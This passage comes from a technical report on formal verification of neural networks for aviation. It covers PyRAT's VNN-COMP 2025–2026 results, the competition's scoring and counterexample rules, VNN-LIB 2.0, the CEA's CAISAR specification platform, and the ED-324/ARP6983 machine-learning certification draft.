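| Highest possible score | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Counterexamples | 1,018 | 1,082 | 1,093 | 1,182 |
| Proofs | 1,074 | 1,493 | 1,586 | 1,982 |
| Incorrect results | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, took second place in 2025 with 1,430.2 points.

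In 2025, PyRAT found 94% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 72% as many proofs. A good search can find a counterexample without tight bounds on the network, but a proof requires them within the time limit. PyRAT's weakness is therefore in its bounds and splitting, which leaves some problems unsolved but does not lead to wrong answers.

PyRAT found 64 fewer counterexamples than α,β-CROWN in 2025. According to the benchmark tables, SoundnessBench, a set of networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples, accounted for 50 of that difference, and PyRAT scored nothing on it. PyRAT also completed 419 fewer proofs, a gap that was more spread out. Networks for databases and video streaming accounted for 154, sentence classifiers for 102, and two sets of image classifiers, CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet, for 108.

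Hardware probably explains part of this. Kaulen and colleagues list PyRAT as running on a machine without a GPU in 2025, while both tools ahead of it used GPUs. In 2026 PyRAT had a GPU too, and the number of problems it proved on the database and streaming networks rose from 40 to 163 out of 194. But on TinyImageNet it proved 75 properties while α,β-CROWN proved 139, hardly better than the year before, when the counts were 68 and 137. PyRAT's method seems to be what limits it on image networks of this size.

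Avoiding incorrect results helped PyRAT's rank. In 2026 it finished 88 points ahead of NeuralSAT, which had 94 incorrect results. If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" on those 94 problems, it would have scored about 1,866 and taken third place. Not every "incorrect" result is a false proof, because the organisers also count missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate, a newcomer, had 955 of them, which its developer attributes to a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

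### The aerospace benchmarks

Several benchmarks come from aviation or resemble aviation problems. The last column of the table gives the number of tools that matched the best result in 2026, including PyRAT where it did.

| Benchmark | Problems | Solved by PyRAT, 2025 | Solved by PyRAT, 2026 | Tools with the best result, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 185 | 186 | 3 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts (Collins Aerospace) | 62 | 62 | 62 | 7 |
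| Large image network (Collins Aerospace) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 60 | 60 | 60 | 9 |
| Drone stability | 80 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| ACAS Xu, "isomorphic" properties | 50 | not held | 40 | 1 |
| ACAS Xu, "monotonic" properties | 50 | not held | 50 | 4 |

The original ACAS Xu problems no longer distinguish the leading tools. Reluplex needed days for property 1 alone, while the competition now allows 116 seconds per problem. PyRAT took 76 seconds to solve one problem in 2025 and about 2 seconds to solve the same problem in 2026. The 2025 result is more relevant to an engineer who wants PyRAT's protection against rounding errors, because that protection works only on CPUs and PyRAT solved all but one problem without a GPU that year.

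Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, proposed the remaining-life benchmark to give verification researchers a realistic case from future avionics. Its three networks read sensor data and estimate how long a mechanical part will last. Some properties limit how much the estimate may change when sensor readings change by 5% to 40%. Others require the estimate to move in the right direction as a reading changes, or to stay in an expected range under given conditions. PyRAT and most of the other serious entrants solved every problem in both years.

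The network in the second Collins benchmark has 1.2 million inputs, but all six problems have counterexamples that four tools found, so the result gives no evidence that PyRAT can prove anything about a network of that size. The controller in the taxiing benchmark steers from camera images, but the researchers attached an image generator to the front of it, which makes the problem easier by leaving only four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings. A proof then covers only the images this generator can produce, and real cameras may produce others.

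PyRAT did badly on drone stability, where the task is to prove that a neural controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable within a given region of states. It proved none of the 68 true properties, while α,β-CROWN and another tool, Vibecheck, proved them all. The networks are tiny and have six inputs, but small networks can still be hard to verify. Here the property combines the controller with a model of how the drone moves, and PyRAT's bounds evidently can't handle that combination.

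### Vibecheck

Vibecheck came second in 2026 with 2,278.6 points, well ahead of PyRAT and 65 behind the winner. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. They describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote the code under their direction. The tool combines zonotopes, bounds like those of α,β-CROWN, exact solvers and a fast GPU program for branch and bound. It solved 3,108 problems in the regular track, 429 more than PyRAT, with no incorrect results.

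By then, the CEA had worked on PyRAT for about seven years. The comparison is a little unfair because Bak has long experience with verifiers and could draw on published methods, including his rivals'. But his group's older tool, nnenum, finished eleventh in the same competition, so experience alone does not explain the result. AI has made competitive verifiers much easier to write, so a high rank is now weaker evidence of a long engineering effort than it was in 2023.

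A clean score is weaker evidence of reliability for two-month-old software than for a tool that has been used in several competitions and industrial projects. Vibecheck's 1,947 proofs were accepted, meaning that nobody produced a valid counterexample to them.

### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

While preparing the 2025 report, the organisers found that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but satisfied it on another. Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that the organisers would therefore publish two sets of results. The official ranking used no tolerance when checking whether an input violated the property. The alternative accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by up to one millionth.

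Only fifth and sixth place changed overall, but results on some individual benchmarks changed drastically. On MetaRoom, which tests image classifiers against tiny camera movements, PyRAT had the best official result, with 97 proofs and 3 counterexamples. With the tolerance, two of those proofs counted as incorrect, and PyRAT fell from first to fifth of six tools. On CIFAR100, NNV from Vanderbilt University dropped from 100 points to 0 because 19 of its 190 proofs now counted as incorrect. This raised PyRAT's score from 45.3 to 66.7, although its answers stayed the same, because the organisers scale every score to the best tool.

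The official figures were also inconsistent. On CIFAR100, which had 200 problems, NNV earned points for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 properties counted as both proved and refuted. The same happened to at least two properties on MetaRoom, which had 100 problems, where PyRAT had 97 proofs and three rivals had 5 counterexamples each. The MetaRoom overlap does not establish that PyRAT's proofs were false, because the violations were small enough that rounding in the run that checks the counterexample can decide the outcome.

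Ladner and colleagues explain why a tolerance on the inputs is especially harmful. For example, if a network simply returns its input, its output is at most 1 for every input between 0 and 1. But if the checker also accepts an input of 1.0000005, this property counts as false, and a verifier that correctly proved it loses 150 points.

The 2026 rule therefore allows no tolerance on the inputs, and the effect of a counterexample depends on how clearly the output violates the property:

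- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample earns 10 points, and any tool that claimed a proof is wrong.
- If the output violates it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample still earns 10 points, but it cannot refute another tool's proof.

This protects sound verifiers from penalties for rounding, but it sometimes rewards contradictory answers to the same problem. That seems to have happened in a new benchmark on adaptive cruise control. Among its 50 problems, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and PyRAT for 17 counterexamples, so they disagreed at least once and neither lost points. This is acceptable in a competition, but an engineer with two such answers would have to treat the property as unproved, or change the limit so that the network clears it by a wider margin.

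### VNN-LIB 2.0

VNN-LIB 1.0, the earlier version of the property format, had no precise grammar or standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser, and these accepted slightly different files. Ladner and colleagues cite an earlier paper, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, 2025), for the criticism that the format had limited expressiveness. Augustin Lemesle, PyRAT's lead developer, co-wrote that paper.

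These limits forced benchmark proposers to change their networks. The taxiing property relates the controller's output to its input, which VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express, so the proposers added connections that copy the inputs into the output. A power-grid benchmark needed sines and cosines, and its proposers built those into the network too. Each such change can introduce a mistake, because the verifier then analyses a network that is not meant to be deployed.

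VNN-LIB 2.0 has a formal grammar, checks the types of inputs and outputs, and allows non-linear operations and several networks in one property. Its developers supply readers for C++, Python, Julia and OCaml. In 2026, every regular benchmark came in both the old and new versions of VNN-LIB, while four extended benchmarks came only in the new one. PyRAT did well on three of these four, placing second, ahead of Vibecheck, on the "isomorphic" ACAS Xu problems. It solved none of the 50 problems in the fourth. The organisers want to use only VNN-LIB 2.0 from 2027.

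### What a rank is worth to an aircraft programme

Most of the people who run VNN-COMP also build verifiers. VNN-COMP names Bak and Taylor Johnson, of the NNV team, as general chairs. Julien Girard-Satabin of the CEA co-authored the 2026 report, and CEA-List helped pay for the computing in 2025. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field. The organisers publish the problems, results and scoring scripts, so outsiders can check them.

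The choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, and these account for 271 of the 396 proofs by which it beat PyRAT. Vibecheck did nearly as well on those seven, so the result is not a sign of cheating. But most of them involve images, databases or synthetic tests, so a manufacturer with a small collision avoidance network learns little from them.

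The competition also cannot check the proofs it counts. SobolBox, a tool from IIT Gandhinagar, samples inputs and declares a property proved if it finds no violation, a method its own developer calls unsound. In 2025 it received credit for 1,122 proofs, more than PyRAT. In 2026 the tool ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties of a transformer benchmark on which α,β-CROWN proved 123. Nobody refuted ACT's claims, so it received full marks, which lowered every other tool's score. PyRAT's 70 proofs earned 35 points instead of the 57 they would have earned without ACT.

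The competition's time limits are also stricter than an aircraft programme needs. A manufacturer that verifies a network once before certification can let a proof run for a week, so some of PyRAT's timeouts would not matter. However, the teams choose the settings for their own tools, and an engineer without their experience might get worse results. SuperSimple, a basic entry meant to show what a non-expert could achieve, solved 1,551 of the 3,373 regular problems, while PyRAT solved 2,679.

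CEA-List presents PyRAT's 2023 and 2024 places as recognition that it is a top-tier tool, and the later results support this. For a network like those of ACAS Xu, though, the difference between first and third place does not matter, because all three leading tools solve every problem. The choice then depends on factors VNN-COMP does not score, such as protection against rounding errors, documentation, and whether someone will still fix the tool in ten years. For a network that reads camera images, PyRAT is at a disadvantage because it proves fewer properties, and a manufacturer should try α,β-CROWN on its own properties before settling on PyRAT alone.

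## CAISAR: one specification language for many verifiers

CAISAR, the CEA's open-source platform, takes a single specification and translates it for each verifier. It has no proof method of its own. Verifiers accept different operations and need different settings, and an engineer who rewrites a property by hand for each one can easily end up checking slightly different properties. With CAISAR, engineers can write limits in feet instead of the rescaled numbers that a network works with. They can also state properties that cannot be written in the verifiers' usual format, but in the CEA's own experiments, verifiers often ran out of time on these.

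### Three problems with the existing tools

In *The CAISAR Platform*, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) aim to solve three problems: a property format that covers little beyond simple bounds on one network, the difficulty of choosing among many verifiers, and the embedding gap.

The format is VNN-LIB 1.0, and they sum up what it can express in one formula. For every x and y with y = N(x),

if aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every input i,

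then cⱼ ≤ yⱼ ≤ dⱼ for every output j, and yₚ ≤ yₖ for every k in K.

Here a, b, c and d are fixed limits, p is one chosen output, and K is a set of outputs to compare it with. ACAS Xu property 1 uses only one of the output limits, and property 6 uses only the comparison, because the "clear of conflict" output must have the lowest score. The formula leaves out the "or" that VNN-LIB 1.0 also allows, but it describes the typical file well. Such a file cannot refer to a second network. It also gets long, because it lists every input separately. For one handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images, local robustness takes 1,568 input bounds. VNN-LIB 2.0 does allow several networks. Daggitt (2025) announced it in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, a month after the CEA team presented its paper.

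Choosing a verifier is hard because there are so many. In its 2022 paper, *CAISAR*, the team counted more than 20 tools that researchers had produced, upgraded or abandoned in under five years. The tools use different mathematics, and a formulation that suits one may not suit another.

The embedding gap is the difference between the property an engineer states in physical units and the one the verifier checks on rescaled inputs and outputs. Networks learn better from numbers of similar size, so developers usually subtract a mean from each quantity and divide by a range. For the ACAS Xu scores, the mean is about 7.519 and the range about 373.95. The limit of 1,500 in property 1 therefore becomes

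(1,500 − 7.519) / 373.95 ≈ 3.991.

The verifier receives only the rescaled limit, 3.991. If somebody computed it with the mean from a different training set, the verifier would prove a property with the wrong limit, and nobody could spot the mistake from the property file. The ONNX file wouldn't help either, because the rescaling normally happens in separate code that runs before and after the network.

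### From specification to verdict

The CEA team first tried to analyse networks with Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs. Frama-C scaled so badly that even a naive tool written specifically for neural networks soon did better. The team therefore built a separate platform, but reused much of Why3 (an established system for proving ordinary programs correct), including its language, WhyML.

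A WhyML specification treats a network as a mathematical function on lists of numbers. Suppose an engineer has compressed a network with five inputs and wants to prove that its first output stays within 0.125 of the original's. Slightly simplified, the specification looks like this:

```
goal compression_is_harmless:
  let original = read_model "original.onnx" in
  let small = read_model "small.onnx" in
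  forall x. has_length x 5 -> every_element_between x 0.0 1.0 ->
    -0.125 <= (original @@ x)[0] - (small @@ x)[0] <= 0.125
```

The @@ operator applies a network to a list of inputs, and [0] picks the first output. CAISAR adds these operations to WhyML, along with others that load a set of labelled examples or apply a function to every element of a list.

CAISAR begins by interpreting these additions. It loads the two networks, replaces x with five separate unknowns, x₀ to x₄, and turns the condition on "every element" into ten bounds. If the specification refers to a dataset, CAISAR checks the property for each example in it. This stage requires CAISAR to determine the length of every list, so the engineer has to state that x has five elements. The stage also cannot directly handle statements that combine "for every" with "there exists", such as "for every position of the intruder, there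 exists a speed at which the network advises no turn".

CAISAR converts each neural network into its own graph format, the Neural Intermediate Representation. Each node stores an operation, the shapes of its input and output, and the type of number it uses. The format closely follows ONNX but covers only some of its 193 operations. CAISAR can edit the graph and export it as an ONNX file or as logical formulas.

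The last translation depends on the verifier. For tools that search for counterexamples, CAISAR negates the property, as in a VNN-LIB file. It then runs the verifier and shows the user its answer.

A developer can connect a new verifier to CAISAR without changing the verifier. According to *package caisar*, on the package site for the programming language OCaml, the developer describes which theories the verifier supports, supplies the command that starts it and, if necessary, writes a component that prints queries in its format. CAISAR already supports PyRAT, α,β-CROWN, nnenum and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. It also supports SAVer, a verifier for support vector machines, and general-purpose logic solvers such as Z3 and cvc5.

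AIMOS, one of the supported tools, tests networks instead of proving properties about them. It transforms inputs in ways that should have a predictable effect on the output. The CEA team used it on ACAS Xu to check whether symmetrical encounters led to symmetrical advisories. They did in 89.7% of cases for the networks whose previous advisory was clear of conflict, and in 95.3% to 99.8% for the others. These tests prove nothing about untested inputs, but they quickly revealed a defect that none of the ten standard properties describes.

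CAISAR's developers wrote in 2022 that users should not have to decide which tool suits their problem, but the verification command still requires users to name one. In 2025, Alberti and colleagues were still developing rules to recommend a verifier based on past successes. CAISAR can run several tools on the same task and report which succeeded, but the tools don't yet work together. CEA-List's *AI robustness and safety characterization software* describes such cooperation as a future milestone. For now, CAISAR makes it easy to try another verifier, but the engineer still has to know which ones are worth trying.

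### Moving the specification into the network

How can a verifier that accepts one network and a few bounds check a property of two networks? CAISAR builds a new network that contains both. Alberti and colleagues explain this with a network nn1, which has one input, and a network nn2, which has two. The property to prove is

nn2(nn1(x₁), x₁ + ε) + nn1(x₀) > 0

for all x₀, x₁ and ε within given bounds. VNN-LIB 1.0 cannot express this, because the formula adds ε to an input, uses two networks and feeds the output of one into the other.

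But addition is also an ONNX operation, and networks consist of ONNX operations. CAISAR therefore builds a network nn3 with the three inputs x₀, x₁ and ε:

1. Three nodes each pick out one of the inputs.
2. An addition node computes x₁ + ε.
3. A copy of nn1 processes x₁.
4. Another node joins the results of steps 2 and 3 into a list, which goes into a copy of nn2.
5. A second copy of nn1 processes x₀, and a final node adds its output to that of nn2.

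The property is now simply

nn3(x₀, x₁, ε) > 0,

with the same bounds on the inputs as before. This fits VNN-LIB 1.0, and a verifier can treat nn3 like any other network, provided it supports the operations that CAISAR has inserted.

Merging can also make possible a proof that separate analyses would miss. Let nn1(x) be max(0, x) and nn2(a, b) be a − b, with x₀ in [1, 2], x₁ in [0, 1] and ε in [−0.1, 0.1], and consider the sum nn1(x₀) + nn2(nn1(x₁), x₁ + ε). Bounding each part separately puts nn1(x₁) in [0, 1] and x₁ + ε in [−0.1, 1.1], so their difference could be as low as −1.1. Adding nn1(x₀), which is at least 1, gives a lower bound of −0.1, and the proof fails. In the merged network, a verifier that uses zonotopes tracks the dependence of both parts on the same x₁, so the x₁ terms cancel and leave x₀ − ε, which is at least 0.9.

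CAISAR closes the embedding gap in the same way. The engineer writes the rescaling formulas into the specification, and CAISAR adds them to the network as extra operations at the beginning and end. The new network takes distances in feet and returns unscaled scores, so the specification of property 1 can use the original limit of 1,500.

PyRAT's difference layer and the hand-edited taxiing network in VNN-COMP already put part of a property into the network. CAISAR automates such changes, which removes one source of human error, but the user then has to trust CAISAR's translation. As a partial check, the user can have CAISAR save the merged network as an ONNX file and test whether it gives the same outputs as the original networks and formulas.

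Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, call the merging of networks unsatisfactory. A verifier that receives a single merged graph cannot tell that two parts of it are copies of the same network, so it cannot reuse bounds from one copy for the other. It also analyses a file that will not be installed on the aircraft. The objection about reuse is strong for nn3, which contains nn1 twice. The objection about the file is less convincing for rescaling, since the onboard software has to rescale its inputs too, and a query that includes this step is closer to the full program than one without it.

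Alberti and colleagues acknowledge another drawback. CAISAR splits the list of inputs into single numbers and processes each in its own node, but verifiers are fastest when they handle large blocks of numbers at once. They also limit the translation to simple arithmetic, because few verifiers support ONNX operations such as "if".

### Support vector machines as graphs

The same graph format allows neural network verifiers to analyse support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. To separate two classes, training selects some examples near the boundary between them, called support vectors. The classifier compares a new input x with each support vector S and computes

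i + Σ c₁ f(x ⊗ S₁) − Σ c₂ f(x ⊗ S₂).

The first sum runs over the support vectors of class 1 and the second over those of class 2. The symbol ⊗ stands for the comparison, and f is an optional non-linear function. Training determines the coefficients c, which weight the support vectors, and the constant i. The classifier chooses class 1 if the result is positive and class 2 if it is negative.

With more than two classes, the classifier runs one such contest for every pair and outputs the class that wins the most. Ten digits make 45 pairs, and each digit can win between 0 and 9 contests.

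CAISAR translates all of this into a short graph. The graph multiplies the input by all the support vectors and applies f if there is one. It then multiplies the results by the coefficients, adds the constants and uses a sign operation to find the winner of each pair. The last layer adds up the wins. The sign operation is awkward for a verifier because its output jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. If the verifier's bounds for a pair include zero, it has to allow for either winner.

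### What the verifiers could prove

To measure how much harder verification is in physical units, the CEA team ran four verifiers on the ten ACAS Xu properties, using one network per property. They checked every property twice, once with rescaled numbers and once in physical units with the rescaling inside the network. The time limit for most properties was about four minutes. The table leaves out Marabou, which failed on every property in physical units because it cannot handle the operation that joins numbers into a list. Its Python wrapper, maraboupy, supports more operations.

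| Property | PyRAT, rescaled | PyRAT, physical units | nnenum, rescaled | nnenum, physical units | maraboupy, physical units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proved, 8 s | Proved, 11 s | Proved, 4 s | Proved, 4 s | Timed out |
| 2 | Proved, 19 s | Proved, 38 s | Proved, 4 s | Crashed | Timed out |
| 3 | Timed out | Timed out | Proved, 4 s | Proved, 4 s | Timed out |
| 4 | Proved, 25 s | Timed out | Proved, 4 s | Proved, 4 s | False counterexample |
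| 5 | Timed out | Timed out | Proved, 4 s | Proved, 5 s | False counterexample |
| 6 | Proved, 156 s | Timed out | Proved, 7 s | Crashed | Timed out |
| 7 | Timed out | Timed out | Refuted, 119 s | Crashed | Timed out |
| 8 | Timed out | Timed out | Refuted, 4 s | Refuted, 4 s | Timed out |
| 9 | Proved, 61 s | Timed out | Proved, 6 s | Proved, 9 s | False counterexample |
| 10 | Proved, 13 s | Timed out | Proved, 4 s | Proved, 5 s | False counterexample |

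PyRAT proved six properties in rescaled form but only two in physical units, and it timed out on all the others. The timeouts probably occur because CAISAR's many small nodes slow down each analysis, which branch and bound repeats many times. Looser zonotope bounds are a less likely cause, since the rescaling is linear and should not have loosened them.

The results for nnenum suggest that this drop in performance is avoidable. It lost three answers in physical units, but all three were crashes from a known bug in the code that reads ONNX files. On the other seven properties, it was nearly as fast as before. The same edited graph evidently affects the two tools very differently, so the CEA could probably recover most of PyRAT's lost proofs by simplifying the graph before PyRAT analyses it.

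PyRAT also did worse here on the rescaled properties than in VNN-COMP 2025, although the time limit there was shorter. The settings may explain part of the difference, because PyRAT's developers chose them for the competition, while CAISAR comes with a default configuration for each verifier. The hardware and the version of PyRAT may matter too. nnenum was clearly the best of these tools for this job but finished eleventh in the 2026 competition, so an engineer who picked a verifier by rank would have missed it.

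The experiment also exposed errors in maraboupy. When the properties were stated in physical units, it reported counterexamples to properties 4, 5, 9 and 10, although all four are true. It also reported one for the rescaled version of property 10, which Marabou itself proved. For property 10, maraboupy had warned about a loss of numerical accuracy. Alberti and colleagues suspect a mismatch in precision, because CAISAR writes its specifications with 64-bit numbers while the ACAS Xu networks use 32-bit ones, and they reported the problem to Marabou's developers. This is the best evidence for CAISAR's approach, because maraboupy's output alone would not have revealed the problem. When several tools check one specification, a disagreement points to a fault in a tool or in the translation.

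For support vector machines, the team checked the local robustness of a published MNIST digit classifier around ten images. PyRAT, run through CAISAR, agreed with SAVer on all ten, finding eight properties true and two false. SAVer took about 45 milliseconds per image and PyRAT about 20 seconds, roughly 450 times as long. The times barely varied between images, whether or not the property held. SAVer can only check robustness and no longer seems to be under active development, so PyRAT may be the only option for other properties. Ten images and one linear classifier, the simplest kind, are too few to show how PyRAT would perform on harder cases.

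The experiments with two neural networks went worse. One property concerned a chain in which the second network processes the first one's output. The second network had to keep choosing the same class when the inputs to the first changed by up to 0.01. PyRAT and nnenum both timed out after an hour, and only maraboupy reported a result, which was that the property was false. Because maraboupy had made errors on ACAS Xu, this result is weak evidence until somebody runs the two networks on the counterexample. The other property was the comparison in the WhyML example above, with a maximum difference of 0.125, and every verifier timed out on it.

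### The price of a richer specification

CAISAR's language can therefore express much more than current verifiers can prove. Alberti and colleagues do not settle how much of a specification should go into the network. Putting more into the network makes the specification shorter and clearer for the engineer, but the verifier must then analyse a larger and more irregular graph.

For ACAS Xu, a program could close the embedding gap with less computation by converting the limits in the specification and leaving the network unchanged. The limits are constants and the rescaling is a simple calculation on each number, so 1,500 would become 3.991. PyRAT would then be as fast as on the original problem. The program would have to round in the safe direction. A limit of 3.9912 would permit a score of 1,500.03, whereas 3.9911 is slightly stricter than necessary. This shortcut works only for simple limits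 and linear rescaling, but many properties of small control networks take that form. An engineer could still use the version in physical units to check a sample of the converted results.

Verifiers themselves need better support for properties that involve two networks. With VNN-LIB 2.0, a query can declare that two networks are identical or have the same structure, and the verifier can then share bounds between them. PyRAT solved most of the VNN-COMP 2026 problems about pairs of ACAS Xu networks in this format. This suggests that merging the networks, and not just the difficulty of the question, contributed to the timeouts in the CEA experiment in 2025, though the comparison is loose because the properties were different and PyRAT was a newer version running on a GPU. If more verifiers adopt the new format, CAISAR will probably need to merge networks less often, and its main value will be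 its readable language and its use in comparing tools.

### Version 5.0 and confidence-based properties

CAISAR 5.0 appeared on 19 December 2025. According to the changelog in OCaml's *package caisar* (2025), it has an option that lets users trade speed for precision in the same way for every supported verifier, which could help with the problem of default settings. CAISAR can now also translate support vector machines with a radial basis function, a common non-linear choice for f. The previous version, from June 2025, added quantised networks, whose low-precision integers suit small onboard computers. OCaml already lists version 6.0.

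The largest addition in CAISAR 5.0 is support for properties that cover a whole input domain. CAISAR's news page (2025) calls them "confidence-based properties" and presents them as a remedy for the narrow scope of local robustness, which CAISAR checks only around the examples in a dataset.

Extending local robustness to every possible input does not work, because almost any useful classifier would fail. Wherever the answer changes from one class to another, there are two nearly identical inputs on either side of the boundary with different answers. Athavale, Bartocci, Christakis and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024). They require a stable answer only where the network is confident:

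for all x and x′ in the domain: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and the confidence at x is at least κ, then N chooses the same class for x and x′.

The confidence is usually the probability that a softmax layer assigns to the winning class, and the engineer chooses the threshold κ.

Take a classifier with a single input x between 0 and 1. It gives class A a score of 0 and class B a score of 10(x − 0.5), so it switches from A to B at 0.5. Let ε be 0.1. A change of this size can alter the answer only if x is within 0.1 of the boundary, and there the confidence is at most

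1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73.

The property therefore holds for every x in the domain when κ = 0.75. It fails when κ = 0.7, because the classifier chooses B with a confidence of 0.71 at x = 0.59 but chooses A at x = 0.49.

Such a guarantee would be more useful for an aircraft system than a list of robust examples, because the onboard software could act on the network's answer when its confidence is above κ and hand over to a conventional program otherwise. But the property does not require the answer to be right, and networks are often confident when they are wrong. It also suits small networks with physical inputs much better than image networks, because almost all of an image network's "whole domain" is meaningless noise.

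The CEA's job offer *Confidence-based safety properties in CAISAR* advertised a five-to-six-month internship, available from March 2025, to design, build and test this addition. Such a property is again easier to state than to prove. The verifier has to analyse two copies of the network at once, because the property compares two runs, and it has to keep the softmax layer, which determines the confidence.

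Rough approximations cause false alarms. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) compares its own tool, TwoSafe, with the one from Athavale and colleagues, with a limit of two hours per run. The older tool often reported counterexamples that were not real. Whenever TwoSafe proved a property that the older tool claimed to refute, manual inspection showed that the counterexample was false. TwoSafe uses zonotopes to track the difference between two executions of the network directly, and PyRAT's zonotopes would be a natural starting point for the same technique.

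## What the aviation standard for machine learning asks for

A proof from PyRAT helps a manufacturer with certification only if the aviation authority agrees on what the proof is evidence for. ED-324/ARP6983 is an attempt to reach that agreement for the whole industry. Two committees have worked on it together since 2019: WG-114 of EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, and G-34 of SAE International, an American standards body. Companies, universities and aviation authorities contribute. French industry has a strong position in WG-114, since EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists Sandrine Serres of Airbus and Fateh Kaakai of Thales as the group's chairs.

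The main French groundwork is *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), from DEEL, a project on dependable and explainable learning at IRT Saint Exupéry. It traces how the rules for a large aircraft lead down to its parts. The certification specification points to recommended practices for developing and assessing whole systems, and these lead to DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware. In principle these standards suit any technology, but they date from when machine learning was much less mature. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, name the white paper as one of three documents that helped shape the new standard's main concepts, along with guidance from the University of York and an American standard for autonomous vehicles.

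### A draft with a slipping date

In late 2026, EUROCAE still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. The date has slipped at least twice. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024), which applied an interim version of the workflow, gave the second quarter of 2025 as the expected publication date. By August 2025 the target was June 2026, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides by SAE International and EUROCAE for a meeting with the FAA, the American aviation authority. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from a first SAE ballot and planned a second ballot for March 2026.

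The title has also become more modest. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) described the document as a "process standard" for certification approval. The slides from the same month use "guidelines" instead, and the current title uses "considerations". The new wording probably leaves manufacturers and authorities more room to agree on other methods. EUROCAE doesn't plan to publish the supporting information and use cases until June 2027, so the first users will have to interpret the text without them.

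The first issue covers models that engineers train once, from examples with known answers, and that do not keep learning in service. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems on the ground. Aviation grades software from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions whose failure would not affect safety. Level C corresponds to a "major" failure and D to a "minor" one. The document applies only up to level C, so manufacturers cannot use it for functions that the safety assessment puts at A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for those levels.

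### From requirements to the target computer

ED-324 leaves the existing standards in place and adds a layer for machine learning between the system as a whole and its individual software and hardware. This layer deals with the "ML constituent", which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need. For ACAS Xu, the constituent would include the networks and the code that rescales their inputs. A property stated in feet, which CAISAR accepts, is therefore closer to what the manufacturer has to show than one stated in rescaled numbers.

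The table combines the steps that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe with an earlier outline by Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*.

| Step | What the manufacturer must show | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and ODD | The requirements are correct, complete and suited to their purpose | Expert review |
| Data | The data are accurate, correctly labelled and representative of the ODD | Review and statistics |
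| Training | The model reaches its performance target | Records and measurements |
| Trained model | The model has no unintended behaviour | Tests, statistics and possibly proofs |
| Implementation | The software or hardware meets the existing standards | DO-178C or DO-254 |
| Integration | The installed model keeps the properties of the trained one | Tests on the target computer |

The ODD, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work, determines which inputs matter in all the later steps. It also limits the set X that a verifier analyses, though the two need not match. An ODD might include altitudes up to 40,000 feet and outside temperatures up to 50 °C, but never both together. A verifier that receives only the two ranges also checks the impossible combinations. A proof then still covers the whole ODD, but a counterexample may be a situation that cannot occur.

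In the data step, engineers divide the examples into separate sets for training, validation and testing. A gap in the training data can cause unintended behaviour, and no verifier can find the gap from the network alone. Training records serve part of the purpose that traceability serves in ordinary software, because they link each version of the model to the data, tools and settings that produced it.

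Before software engineers can implement the trained model, they need a fixed description of its operations, weights and data processing. Even a small ambiguity, such as the order of additions, can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8 and rounds to 1,001. The same weights can therefore give different outputs on the training machine and the onboard computer.

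DO-178C then applies to the resulting software as usual. But testing the software on its own can't establish that it behaves like the trained model, so Bezzecchi and colleagues say engineers must assess this after integrating the software into the larger system. A verifier can help earlier by proving that a compressed network stays close to the original, as in the CAISAR example with a limit of 0.125. The verifier still analyses a file rather than the flight computer, so tests on that computer are still necessary.

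### Where a proof can count

Under DO-178C, engineers verify software through reviews, analyses and tests. DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, lets them replace some of this work with proofs if the method is sound and they justify its assumptions. They must still run tests on the target computer. A PyRAT proof computed on a GPU would probably not be sufficient evidence on its own, because the method must be sound and PyRAT does not control rounding errors on GPUs.

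With ordinary software, engineers can prove that one piece of code meets the requirement written for it. The individual neurons of a network have no such requirements, so a proof has to concern the network as a whole. Its most useful role is to show the absence of unintended behaviour, which engineers normally investigate by checking that tests exercise all the code. Cofer breaks this down into three questions about the trained model:

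- generalisation: how does it respond to inputs within the ODD that lie between the training examples?
- stability: can a small change to a training example cause a large change in the output?
- robustness: how does it respond near the boundary of the ODD?

What verifier developers call local robustness is thus "stability" in Cofer's outline. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, a talk at ANITI, gives an example with Airbus's open-source tools. The network predicts stresses in an aircraft structure from the loads on it, so that airlines can adapt maintenance to each aircraft. It has 216 inputs, 81 outputs and 165 neurons in two hidden layers. For a test point X and a nearby input Z, Ducoffe defines

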